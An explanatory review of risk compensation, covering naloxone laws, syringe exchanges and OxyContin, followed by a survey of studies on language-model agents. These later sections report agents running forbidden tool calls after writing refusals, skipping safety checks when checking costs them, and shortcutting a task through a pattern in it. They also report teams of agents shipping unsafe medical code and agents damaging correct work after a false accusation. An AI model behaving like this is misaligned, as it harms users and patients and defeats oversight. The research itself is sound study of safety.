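A syringe exchange hands out sterile needles and takes back used ones, so that people don't share them and pass on HIV or hepatitis C. This makes each injection less likely to cause an infection, but it doesn't make an overdose less deadly.

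Hardly anyone disputes that naloxone works on a single overdose. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* describes community studies as consistently finding that it does. The dispute is over whether a law that widens access to naloxone reduces deaths across a state, which also depends on how many people obtain it and how they use drugs afterwards.

In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), the economists Doleac and Mukherjee made the best-known argument that wider access to naloxone will lead drug users to take more risk. They expected access to increase opioid use in two ways. A lower risk of death might lead some people to start using opioids, use more, or choose stronger drugs, which is risk compensation. People saved by naloxone may also keep using drugs, which raises the number of users without anyone taking more risk. Doleac and Mukherjee could not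 separate the two effects in their data. In *The moral hazard of quantitative social science* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman objected to calling drug users' survival an unintended effect, since naloxone is meant to save them.

Doleac and Mukherjee argue that users of addictive drugs respond to incentives, although risk compensation may seem to require more planning than an addicted person is likely to do. Drinkers buy less alcohol when taxes rise, and heroin users in Australia cut down when a shortage raised the price. They also cite research in which treating people for HIV more than doubled their number of sexual partners.

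On the other hand, naloxone can bring on withdrawal, and it cancels the effect of the drug the person has just taken. A user with naloxone nearby therefore still has good reason to avoid an overdose, just as a driver wearing a seat belt still has reason to avoid paying for a wrecked car.

### How much extra risk would cancel the benefit

Suppose a region has 1,000 overdoses a year, and 100 of them are fatal. Naloxone then becomes available at one overdose in ten, where it prevents nine out of ten of the deaths that would have occurred. If nobody changes how they use drugs, 91 people die each year instead of 100.

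If every user in the region then took more risk, overdoses would have to rise by about 10% to bring deaths back to 100. But if only the people with naloxone took more risk, their overdoses would have to rise tenfold, from 100 a year to 1,000, because so few of those overdoses are now fatal.

So people who have naloxone nearby could hardly produce a complete offset by themselves. People without it would have to take more risk too, perhaps because they expect the police or a friend to bring some. Or users could switch to a drug that naloxone reverses less reliably. Doleac and Mukherjee suggest that this happened with fentanyl, a very potent opioid that dealers often mix into heroin.

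### Doleac and Mukherjee on state laws

American states passed laws that let people get naloxone without seeing a doctor, for example through a standing order that covers anyone who walks into a pharmacy. They passed these laws at different times, so Doleac and Mukherjee could use the same staggered design that researchers had used to study seat-belt laws.

Most of their data ran from 2010 to 2015. They focused on urban areas, where they expected the laws to matter most. They controlled for lasting differences between places, national changes from month to month, a straight-line trend in each state, and other opioid laws.

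| Outcome in urban areas | Estimated change after a naloxone law |
|---|---|
| Google searches for naloxone | Up 7% |
| Google searches for drug rehabilitation | Down 1.4% |
| Arrests for possessing opioids | Up 17% |
| Arrests for selling opioids | Up 27% |
| Opioid-related emergency-room visits | Up 15% |
| Opioid-related theft | Up 30% |
| All theft | Up 0.3%, which could be chance |
| Opioid-related deaths | No detectable change |

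Opioid-related theft rose by 0.4 thefts a month per million residents. The rise looks large as a percentage because such thefts are rare in police records.

If overdoses rose by 15%, as emergency visits did, and deaths stayed level, the chance of dying in an overdose must have fallen by about 13%. The extra overdoses would have cancelled all of that gain, so the offset fraction would be 1.

The national average for deaths combines very different regional results. In the Midwest, opioid deaths rose by 14% and deaths involving fentanyl by 84%. Opioid deaths also rose in the South and fell in the West and Northeast, but those changes could have been due to chance. Doleac and Mukherjee found signs that the laws worked better where drug treatment was easier to get, though the estimates were imprecise.

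Some of these regional results depend on a single state. The rise in Midwestern deaths is no longer statistically significant without Michigan. In the Northeast, leaving out New York turns a fall in deaths into a rise larger than the Midwest's.

In 2022 Doleac and Mukherjee published a journal version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, which kept the main findings on emergency visits, theft and deaths. It concluded that naloxone has "a clear and important role in harm reduction" but may do little to lower the death toll without other measures. Even in the 2018 version, Doleac and Mukherjee said that their results did not necessarily mean states should stop supplying naloxone.

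### A study that found fewer deaths

Another group of economists, Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019), found nearly the opposite in *With a Little Help from My Friends*. They found that opioid deaths were 9% to 10% lower after a state adopted a naloxone law. In an earlier version of the paper, which used death records from 1999 to 2014, they also found no increase in the recreational use of prescription painkillers.

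Doleac and Mukherjee argue that their estimates are more precise because they used monthly figures for cities and counties instead of annual figures for states, and controlled for more of the other opioid laws. They also had data for 2015, which matters because most states passed their laws in 2014 or later.

Rees and colleagues report that states that passed naloxone laws before 2011 seem to account for the fall in deaths, so their result provides little evidence about later laws. But the early laws took effect before fentanyl spread widely, which makes their effects easier to see. Researchers have also disagreed about which laws to count, since some only protect doctors or bystanders from being sued, while others let a pharmacist supply naloxone to anyone.

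### Whether the laws put naloxone in people's hands

Leana Wen, then Baltimore's health commissioner, objected that the study assumed a law gives everyone immediate access to naloxone (CNBC, *A controversial study suggests anti-overdose med naloxone increases reckless opioid use*, 2018). The Conversation's *Naloxone remains controversial to some, but here's why it shouldn't be* adds that naloxone was still scarce in some places where deaths kept rising, such as New Hampshire and the county around Cleveland, Ohio.

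Doleac and Mukherjee had no national figures on naloxone supply, so they used Google searches as a substitute. They did have figures for Baltimore, where a city programme distributed about 508 kits a year from 2010 to 2014, 2,515 in 2015 and 9,339 in 2016. Maryland's law took effect in October 2015. *Association Between a State Law Allowing Pharmacists to Dispense Naloxone* reports that Ohio pharmacies dispensed more naloxone after a law let them supply it without a prescription. So some laws increased supply, though not necessarily straight away.

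Doleac and Mukherjee reply that if a law changed access only slightly, their method would underestimate the effect of naloxone itself. This is true if nothing else changed. But such a small change in access would also make their results harder to believe. If few users had obtained naloxone by the end of 2015, the laws are unlikely to have caused a 15% rise in emergency visits, and something else probably contributed.

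Emergency visits are also an ambiguous measure. Alex Gertner, a doctoral student in North Carolina quoted by Notes on Liberty, pointed out that people who receive naloxone are generally told to seek medical care. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 overdoses lead to a hospital visit. If bystanders revive another 90 people who would otherwise have stayed at home and send them to hospital, visits rise by 15% with no increase in overdoses.

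Doleac and Mukherjee had considered this possibility and argued that if more people were getting help, deaths should have fallen, but they did not. That argument works only if nothing else was pushing deaths up at the time. They also cited a Baltimore survey in which fewer people said they would call an ambulance after training to use naloxone.

### The arrival of fentanyl

Fentanyl was spreading through the American heroin supply between 2013 and 2015, when, by Gelman's count, 39 states expanded access to naloxone. If fentanyl reached a state at about the time its naloxone law took effect, deaths and emergency visits would rise whether or not naloxone made anyone feel safer.

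The controls in the 2018 paper don't deal with this well. A straight-line trend can allow for a steady rise in deaths, but not for the sudden arrival of a much deadlier drug. Doleac and Mukherjee also checked whether naloxone laws affected deaths from suicide, heart disease or car crashes, and found no effect. This is evidence against a general worsening of health or rise in recklessness, but fentanyl would not have affected most of those deaths either. According to The Conversation, the data on fentanyl were too unreliable for Doleac and Mukherjee to control for it directly.

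The regional pattern fits both explanations. Heroin in the western states is more often a sticky black tar, which doesn't mix easily with fentanyl. Doleac and Mukherjee suggest that deaths may have fallen in the West because users and dealers there could not easily switch to something stronger in response to the laws. But fewer people in the West would also have died if fentanyl had not arrived there yet, even if nobody had changed their behavior in response to naloxone.

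A later study, *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018*, reports that after naloxone laws, overdose deaths rose by about 1,344 per 300 million people and deaths involving cocaine rose by about 558 per 300 million. The overall rise fits Doleac and Mukherjee's account, but naloxone does not reverse the effects of cocaine, so it gives cocaine users little reason to feel safer. The more likely explanation is that fentanyl was getting into cocaine as well as heroin, or that states passed naloxone laws when their overdose problem was already getting worse.

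Doleac did not accept that the critics had the better evidence. Filter's *Reform Funder Under Fire for Hiring Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Researcher* quotes her as saying in 2018 that public health has too many people who don't understand rigorous methods, and that "many of their strongly-held priors are not evidence-based".

### How a staggered design can go wrong

The design has another weakness, unrelated to fentanyl. Once most states have a law, the usual statistical model uses states that passed one early as a comparison group for states that passed one late. This is a problem if the effect of the early laws is still growing.

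Suppose two states would each have 100 overdose deaths a year without a naloxone law. Such a law prevents 5 deaths in its first year, 10 in its second and 20 in its third, as more kits reach users. State A's law begins in 2013 and State B's in 2015. Between 2014 and 2015, deaths fall from 90 to 80 in State A and from 100 to 95 in State B. Because deaths fell by 5 fewer in State B, a researcher who used State A as the comparison would conclude that State B's law caused 5 deaths, when it actually prevented 5.

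Stone, Schuler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Choosing an analytic approach* that the usual model averages many comparisons, some sound and some of this faulty kind. Doleac and Mukherjee used a model of this type in 2018. The problem is realistic, because the rapid growth in Baltimore's supply of kits suggests that a law's effect may well increase over time.

Stone and colleagues used four newer methods to estimate the effect of naloxone standing-order laws on overdose deaths, with annual data from every state from 1999 to 2017. One method gave a small fall in the death rate and three gave small rises, but none of the results was statistically significant. They meant the analysis to illustrate the methods, not to evaluate the laws fully.

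The laws may still have had an effect. The estimate that showed a fall had a standard error almost five times its size, so it could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. Even a well-chosen method can reveal little from these data, because 26 of the 44 jurisdictions with a standing order by mid-2017 had adopted it in the last two years of the data, and only seven states had never had one.

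### The 2026 re-analysis

The most direct challenge to Doleac and Mukherjee is a re-analysis by the health economist Alexeev (2026). *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)* reports that some of the law dates were wrong, that nobody could verify the source of the Google data, and that the tests of statistical significance were invalid. Alexeev corrected these problems and used a triple-difference design, which adds a third comparison to the usual ones between states and between periods. In this analysis, naloxone laws did not increase opioid-related emergency admissions.

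Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper* gives more detail on the discrepancies, which is informative even though the magazine supports harm reduction and its verdict is predictable. In the hospital data, 15 states had missing quarters, and the figures for 10 states did not match those in the original study. Alexeev also could not reproduce the crime results from the public police data, and found almost no recorded opioid-related thefts in 2015.

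If Alexeev is right, the main evidence that overdoses increased no longer holds. But drug use and overdoses could have risen while emergency visits stayed level, if more people revived a friend at home and never went to hospital. The result leaves the claim of compensation without good support from state data, and the effect of the laws on deaths remains uncertain.

Any effect may have been small. In *Expert views on state-level naloxone access laws*, the panel expected laws that work through pharmacies to reduce deaths only modestly, because of cost and stigma and because community programmes are better at reaching the people most likely to overdose.

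### Following people who receive naloxone

Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues (2023), in *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training*, used data from a long-running Melbourne study that conducts roughly yearly interviews with people who inject drugs. They analysed 189 people who had trained to respond to overdoses, training that normally includes a supply of naloxone to take home. They compared each person's answers at the first interview after training with their earlier answers.

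When Colledge-Frisby and colleagues compared people only with themselves before and after training, and adjusted for changes such as housing, income and drug treatment, injections fell by 9%, with a margin of error from a 31% fall to a 20% rise. They also found no clear change in how often people injected opioids, took benzodiazepines (sedatives that make an opioid overdose more likely) or used drugs alone. The unadjusted average rose from 10.0 injections a week in interviews before training to 12.9 in those after it, which looks like compensation, but the two averages weight people differently because some gave many more interviews before training than others.

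This result is more reassuring the more protection naloxone gives the people who have it. Suppose injections rise by 20%, the worst case within the margin of error, and overdoses rise in proportion. If naloxone prevents 90% of the deaths these people would otherwise suffer, the extra overdoses cancel only about 2% of the benefit. But participants reported being alone for well over a third of their drug use, when nobody could revive them. If naloxone prevents only a third of their deaths, the same rise in overdoses cancels 40% of the benefit. So the study is good evidence against a complete offset among trained users, but it doesn't rule out a partial one.

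Earlier studies mostly agree. Colledge-Frisby and colleagues describe a 2022 systematic review by Tse and colleagues that found five studies measuring heroin use after people received naloxone. None found an increase, and some found modest decreases. But few of the studies in the review allowed for other changes in people's lives, so they are weaker evidence than their number might suggest.

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. *Randomized controlled pilot trial of naloxone‐on‐release to prevent post‐prison opioid overdose deaths* reports on N-ALIVE, in which researchers randomly chose which prisoners would receive naloxone on release. Among those who later answered a questionnaire, 60 of the 112 people assigned naloxone linked taking part to safer heroin use, compared with 30 of 93 in the control group. The answers are self-reported, and participants knew whether they had received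 naloxone, but the difference is the opposite of what risk compensation would produce.

Interviews suggest a reason. In *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd* (Narcan is a brand of naloxone), ten drug users described being more careful when naloxone was available, because they feared the withdrawal it causes. But a few of the people interviewed in a rural state for *Preventing opioid overdose with peer-administered naloxone* thought that others had become less careful because naloxone was available.

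### Why the two kinds of study can disagree

Studies of individuals follow people who already use drugs. They can't detect someone who starts using opioids because overdoses seem less deadly, or a person without naloxone who takes more risk because the police carry it. A state's death records would include deaths in both groups. The Melbourne study also recorded how often people injected but not how strong the drugs were, so it would miss a user who injected just as often but switched to stronger drugs.

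State records, by contrast, include every kind of response, but they also reflect everything else that happened in the state, including the arrival of fentanyl. Deaths in a state can therefore rise even if naloxone saves people during overdoses and those people inject no more than before.

The evidence from individuals seems more useful for judging compensation, because it measures what people do. It would be more useful still if researchers also recorded doses and drug strength, and followed people who had not yet started using opioids.

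### Syringe exchanges and overdose deaths

Syringe exchanges have prompted a similar argument, but the extra harm would be of a different kind. A clean needle protects against HIV but not against an overdose. If people inject more often because they are less afraid of infection, overdose deaths could rise even while the exchange reduces HIV transmission.

The economist Analisa Packham reported this pattern in a 2022 study of American syringe exchanges. HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18% after exchanges opened, but opioid-related deaths and hospital admissions rose. Packham concluded that exchanges alone may do less than other measures to help people recover from addiction.

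The fall in HIV diagnoses is a real benefit if the exchanges caused it, and the rise in deaths deserves to be taken seriously, but both results are open to doubt because communities don't open exchanges at random. Some open one in response to an outbreak of HIV, and new diagnoses might have fallen anyway as the outbreak passed. Others open one because injecting is becoming more common, and overdose deaths might have risen anyway. The exchanges Packham studied also opened as fentanyl was spreading, so the objection to the naloxone studies applies here too. Data on how often the same people injected before and after an exchange opened would test compensation better.

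Even if Packham's figures are right, they don't give a single offset fraction, because the fraction depends on how deaths are weighed against infections, which the data can't determine. Suppose an exchange prevents 10 HIV infections and leads to 2 extra overdose deaths. The offset fraction is 0 if only infections count, and 1 if one death counts as much as five infections.

### OxyContin and the move to heroin

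The clearest evidence of offsetting in drug policy concerns displacement, in which people switch to another route to harm when one is limited. OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases an opioid slowly. People who misused it crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In 2010 the manufacturer replaced the pills with a version that was much harder to crush.

Doleac and Mukherjee cite two studies of the new pill's effects, one by Alpert, Powell and Pacula and the other by Evans, Lieber and Power. Both found that the pill did not reduce opioid deaths overall, because users switched to heroin. Evans, Lieber and Power estimated that there was one extra heroin death for each prescription opioid death that the change prevented.

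The offset fraction therefore depends on which deaths a researcher counts. Suppose the new pill prevented the 100 prescription opioid deaths it was expected to prevent, but 100 more people died from heroin. A researcher who counted only prescription opioid deaths would calculate an offset fraction of 0 and call the change a complete success, while one who counted all opioid deaths would calculate a fraction of 1.

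This evidence is stronger than the evidence on naloxone laws for two reasons. A company chose when to introduce the new pill and did so in every state at once, so states could not have timed the change in response to their own death rates. Researchers could also compare states by how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand. Alpert, Powell and Pacula found that heroin deaths rose most where misuse had been most common, as one would expect if the new pill was responsible. Heroin deaths also began to climb soon after the change, which would be hard to explain if states with a lot of misuse had been heading for a heroin problem anyway.

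In later work, Powell and Pacula found that the harm exceeded a one-for-one exchange. States with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 also had larger later increases in deaths from fentanyl and cocaine. They argue that the new pill pushed users into illegal markets, which then grew and changed. If so, the offset fraction eventually rose above 1, and a study that stopped after two or three years would have missed the rise.

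Limits on prescribing may have had a similar effect. Most states now run databases that let doctors see which opioids a patient has already received. Doleac and Mukherjee cite research by Mallatt, which found that heroin crime rose in the places where misuse of oxycodone, the opioid in OxyContin, had been most common after states introduced these databases. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions* links fewer deaths from natural opioids, which include several common painkillers, to rules that require doctors to check the database. It also links more deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl to laws that only give doctors access to the database. This second link is weaker evidence of displacement, because fentanyl was spreading in those years regardless of what doctors prescribed.

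## Tests and reports of language-model agents

Researchers have studied protected drivers for half a century but have only begun to study protected language-model agents, meaning language models that use tools, for example to run commands or edit files. In the most direct test of risk compensation, researchers asked models what they would do but did not let them act. Other experiments let agents act but varied something other than how well a safeguard protected them.

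### What models say they would do

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 language models for 30 biases found in people, including risk compensation, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. In each test, the model plays a manager making a decision and answers two versions of the question independently. For risk compensation, the model states in both versions how likely it would be to go ahead, but one version adds a new rule that lowers the risk. Malberg and colleagues generated 1,000 such pairs for each bias, based on 200 business situations.

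The score for a pair is the answer with the rule minus the answer without it, divided by the larger of the two. A positive score means the model accepted more risk once the rule was in place. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, averaged 0.29. A model that answered 50% without the rule and 70% with it would get about that score. Risk compensation ranked 22nd of the 30 biases by average score across all the models.

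A rule can still reduce harm when the score is 0.29. Suppose the rule halves the chance of harm each time a manager goes ahead, and managers go ahead 70% of the time instead of 50%. Total harm falls by 30% instead of 50%, so the offset fraction is 0.4. The response would cancel the whole benefit only if the rule cut the risk each time by 29% or less. Whether this response is a bias is also debatable, since it can be sensible to do something more often when it becomes safer.

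These scores are out of date, because all the models date from 2024 or earlier. They also measure the probabilities models state rather than the actions they take. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports that models often answer "yes" when asked whether a command that wipes a computer is dangerous, but may still run such commands when working as agents. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes cases in which a model wrote a refusal and made the forbidden tool call anyway.

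Risk compensation also requires an agent whose behaviour depends on how much harm it expects. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated replays of a security test at the UK AI Security Institute. In these replays, Anthropic's Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This raises doubts about whether the harm such models expect affects their behaviour.

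### Safety instructions that backfired in Japanese

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, uses risk homeostasis to interpret a difference between English and Japanese simulations. In each of 150 simulations, ten agents interacted as a group, and Fukui varied how many were instructed to behave in an aligned way. As that number increased, a composite index of harmful group behaviour fell by about 1.8 standard deviations in English but rose by about 0.8 in Japanese. Fukui calls this reversal "alignment backfire" and compares it with drivers who cancel the benefit of a safety device.

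Fukui's experiment doesn't support the comparison with risk compensation. A seat belt makes a crash less harmful to the driver, whereas Fukui's instructions told agents how to behave without making the consequences of harmful behaviour any milder for them. Risk homeostasis also predicts a return to the same level of risk, but the English groups moved well below their starting level and the Japanese groups moved above it.

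A second study by Fukui, with 1,174 simulations in 16 languages, found the intended improvement in eight languages and either no effect or a worsening in the other eight. Fukui relates the split to conventions that models absorb from text in each language, such as seeking consensus or deferring to rank. If that is right, the agents were interpreting an instruction differently, not adjusting to perceived safety. The Japanese result is also less secure than the English one. When Fukui tested three families of models, the English improvement held across all three, but the Japanese backfire depended on the model.

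Fukui also suggests that safety instructions move risk from outputs that developers check to group behaviour that they rarely measure. That would be displacement rather than homeostasis, and it seems a more promising idea to test. The simulations are still useful evidence that an instruction can make agents safer in one language and less safe in another.

### Checks that cost one agent and help another

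*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies whether an agent will pay for a safety check that mostly benefits another agent. In the basic game, two agents each choose from a list of options with visible payoffs. One option on each list is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To do so, it must pay a fee and give up a reward for its own work, and it can then post a warning.

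In one version, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team succeeded if the agent checked and failed if it didn't. Team success was worth 1 in total, the agent's own work was worth 0.35, and the agent received a share α of the team's reward. Checking therefore paid the agent only if

α > 0.35 + fee

With a fee of 0.10, for example, checking was worthwhile for the agent only if it received more than 45% of the team's reward. Checking was better for the team even when the agent's share was smaller than that.

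OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this boundary closely. It never checked when checking would lose it 0.05, checked 69% of the time at the break-even point, and always checked when checking would gain it 0.05. Two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra, also switched near the boundary. But Opus checked in 46% of the cases where checking lowered its payoff, and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, did so in 98% of them. Both answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in their written reasoning they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

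That generosity depended on the setting. When two agents played the whole game without a script, Fable checked in 56% of episodes when checking was free and in 6% when the fee was 0.15. Sol checked in 99% of episodes at a fee of 0.15 and in 4% at 0.40.

This is good evidence that some agents take less care when care costs them more, at least when they can read the costs as numbers. It isn't evidence of risk compensation, because the fee changed and the protection didn't. We can use the payoffs to work out what a safeguard might do, though. Suppose a backstop rescues the team in a fraction q of the cases where the agent doesn't check. Checking then adds only 1 − q to the team's expected reward, so an agent with a half share gains from it only if

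0.5 × (1 − q) > 0.35 + fee

With a fee of 0.10, this stops being true once the backstop rescues more than 10% of cases. If it rescued 20%, an agent that maximized its own payoff would stop checking, and team success would fall from 100% to 20%. The payoffs therefore imply that a weak safeguard could backfire badly in this game, but Malenfant did not observe this. A model like Fable, which kept checking at a loss in the scripted version, might not stop checking.

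Malenfant did observe checking nearly disappear for another reason. An automatic method rewrote the instructions for a model called Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its score, which rewarded good outcomes and penalized checks. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the rate of checking fell from 51% to 0.3%. Instead of checking, the new instructions relied on a pattern in the tasks: the option with the highest visible payoff was the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when Malenfant reversed it.

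### Teams that test less

An agent may also take less care because it shares a job with others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and lower costs.

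With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other four models.

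To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents' 24-point advantage on the sepsis task fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours. They attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent treats the safety of the whole system as somebody else's job.

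The 4-point figure may overstate the support for this explanation. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements even though it had to quote evidence. The explanation also had weaker support on the news task, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model. All the agents were Claude models.

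Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that this happens because agents tend to stay within the part of the job they have been given. This is a simpler explanation than risk compensation, in which each agent would relax because eight others might catch its mistakes. A programmer told to write one module may leave the rest alone without feeling any safer. The remedy that worked best fits the simpler explanation. Teams did much better when one agent had explicit responsibility for the safety of the whole system and authority to change any file, and better still when they also had a written safety specification.

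The researchers also tried adding reviewers, a safeguard that might encourage carelessness. Review didn't reliably close the gap. The programmers may have taken less care because they expected a review, or the reviewers may have missed the problems, and the quality of the finished programs doesn't show which happened. Comparing the programmers' first drafts with and without a reviewer would be a fairly simple test of risk compensation.

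### Correct work damaged after a false accusation

Agents sometimes undo their own correct work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks in which an agent with correct work receives a message or file that wrongly attributes a problem to that work. In about half the tasks, the agent has just done the work itself, and in the rest it takes over work from an earlier session. The files contain reasons to think the work is correct, but the agent can't access the facts that would settle the question. It should leave the work unchanged and ask for the missing evidence.

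In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate setting for a fault. No replacement certificate exists, so deleting the setting would take the secure site offline. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and deleted the setting anyway. To measure the damage, Mao and colleagues replayed 60 connection attempts after the deletion, and all of them failed.

The table shows how often each of 14 models accepted the blame and how often it damaged the work. All 14 ran in Claude Code, a program that lets a model work as a coding agent.

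| Model | Accepted the blame | Damaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.7% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 7.9% | 21.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| Hy3 | 17.0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 29.2% | 37.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 33.5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 44.3% | 52.2% |
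| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 58.3% | 54.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

The weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the harmful change. The stronger models more often cited the evidence that the work was correct and then made the change. Claude Opus 5 did this in 11.5% of its runs, and these were more than half of the runs in which it caused damage.

The result resembles the robot that rescues a vase and puts it back on the belt, but the robot was avoiding an impact penalty and would have done so without any complaint. Mao's agents had no such penalty and acted because somebody told them that the work was at fault, so changing a penalty's baseline would not stop them. Much of the damage also did not come from undoing work. In some tasks the agent had an opening to roll back a change, but in others it had an opening to weaken security or send data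 to the wrong place.

Mao and colleagues then tested three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, in Claude Code and three similar programs. Without a remedy, these models damaged the work in 41.9% of runs. One remedy, a gate on irreversible actions, held back each destructive command until the agent cited new evidence or a user confirmed the command again. It lowered the rate to 11.9%. A written rule that required the same kind of evidence, with no gate to enforce it, lowered the rate to 13.2%. A gate that operated only when the recent transcript showed signs of trouble lowered it to 10.8%.

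Agents accepted fewer false accusations with the first gate in place, 23.1% compared with 39.4%. If they had relied on the gate to catch their mistakes, they might have accepted more. This is mildly encouraging, but risk compensation would not predict carelessness here, because the gate made destructive actions harder to carry out without making them less harmful. The gate also required evidence from any agent it stopped, which may have prompted the agent to reconsider. Because every accusation was false, the experiment couldn't measure how often a gate would block a necessary correction.

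### Cheap rollback and the people who build agents

Developers may offset limits on side effects even if their agents don't. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) discusses systems that pair each step of a task with an action that reverses it, such as releasing a held payment if a booking falls through. Before each step, the system estimates the probability that the user wants it and proceeds only if the estimate is above a cutoff. With a high cutoff, the system often asks for confirmation, which irritates users and eventually leads them to approve everything.

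Bhatia and Neuman hypothesize that easy and reliable rollback will tempt developers to lower the cutoff. The agent would then guess more often and make more mistakes, most of which the system would quietly reverse. They call this moral hazard, and the term fits even in its narrow sense, because the developer gets a smoother product while other people bear much of the harm from the errors.

The size of the effect would depend on how far developers lowered the cutoff. Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes in every 1,000 tasks, and rollback can reverse 90% of them. If nothing else changes, rollback leaves 2 mistakes, a benefit of 18. If the developer lowers the cutoff and the agent makes 100 mistakes, 10 remain, so the benefit falls to 10 and the offset fraction is about 0.44. Mistakes would have to rise tenfold, to 200, to cancel the benefit. But nobody can reverse the mistakes that remain. In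 Bhatia and Neuman's main example, an agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, the application then fails, and the user cannot get the deposit back.

Bhatia and Neuman argue for this effect but say that they have not measured it in working systems, and that researchers still dispute risk compensation even in road safety. They nevertheless propose a countermeasure, which is to record every rollback permanently against the agent that made it necessary, much as airlines record near misses.

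An agent might also act less carefully when it has its own rollback tool. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave agents such a tool. The system saves the task's state before each action. If the agent asks to go back or a scheduled review is due, a second model decides whether to restore an earlier state. The agent keeps notes on what went wrong. Average success rates rose by up to 6.57 percentage points.

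That is a real benefit, and people want this kind of undoing, but we can't tell from success rates whether the agents became careless. An agent could make twice as many bad moves, reverse them all, and still finish more tasks. Yu and colleagues also left the underlying models unchanged, so an agent could respond only to what it read about the tool. Training an agent with rollback available might have a larger effect, because mistakes it could reverse would reduce its reward only slightly. To detect carelessness, researchers would have to count the harmful actions agents attempt before any rollback, with and without the tool, and include some actions that the tool cannot reverse.

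## When to expect offsetting from a learner, and how to design for it

Masliah's *Risk Compensation* (2018) uses Hedlund's four conditions to identify when people are unlikely to compensate for a safeguard: when they don't easily notice it, when it doesn't affect them, when they have no motive to change, or when someone tightly controls their behaviour. Each condition has a counterpart in a learner that is usually easier to check, because a designer can read a learner's reward and list its possible actions, while nobody can read a driver's motives.

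| Condition | Evidence from people | Counterpart in a learner | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| They notice the safeguard | Munich taxi drivers responded to anti-lock brakes, while American motorists who hardly noticed theirs did not | In training, the safeguard changes the reward; afterwards, it appears in what the learner observes or reads | A response to safeguards that change the reward in training, and usually none to one added later |
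| It affects them | Drivers seem to respond more to better brakes than to air bags | The safeguard makes some action earn more or cost less | No response if the safeguard reduces only harm that the reward leaves out |
| They have a motive | Taxi drivers earn more by hurrying | The new behaviour has a higher total reward | Offsetting whenever the gain exceeds what the extra actions cost |
| They are free to change | A worker at a fixed-speed machine can't speed up | Some available action reverses the effect or replaces the blocked route | No undoing where damage is permanent; displacement where an unpenalised route exists |

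### Noticing, before and after training

During training, a learner can respond to any safeguard that changes its reward, even one it cannot sense. If a protective beam inside a robot reduced the reward lost in each collision, training would favour policies that collide more often, even if the robot could not detect the beam.

Once training ends, however, the policy is fixed and chooses actions from what the learner observes, so a safeguard that doesn't change the observations can't change the choices. If an engineer fits the workshop robot's padded guard at this stage, it delivers its full benefit until someone retrains the robot.

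Language-model agents are a partial exception. Even if their training is over, they can read about a backup or a reviewer in their instructions and may act differently as a result. When researchers told GPT-4o about a new rule that lowered a risk, it said it was more likely to go ahead. A developer could avoid this by not mentioning the safeguard. That would work for a silent backup, but an agent can't use a rollback tool it doesn't know about.

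Gamble and Walker argue that people don't have to notice a safeguard to take more risk, since their participants did so in a game without knowing that they were wearing protection. Later researchers have cast doubt on that experiment. If the effect is real, mentioning safety equipment in a prompt might also change how a language model behaves in an unrelated task, which would be easy to test.

### Which safeguards affect the reward

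Suppose a factory gives its workers hard hats, while the cost function of a robot working beside them includes only damaged goods. The hats reduce head injuries but don't change the robot's reward, so they create no incentive for it to learn to be less careful around people, and the workers get the full benefit of the hats.

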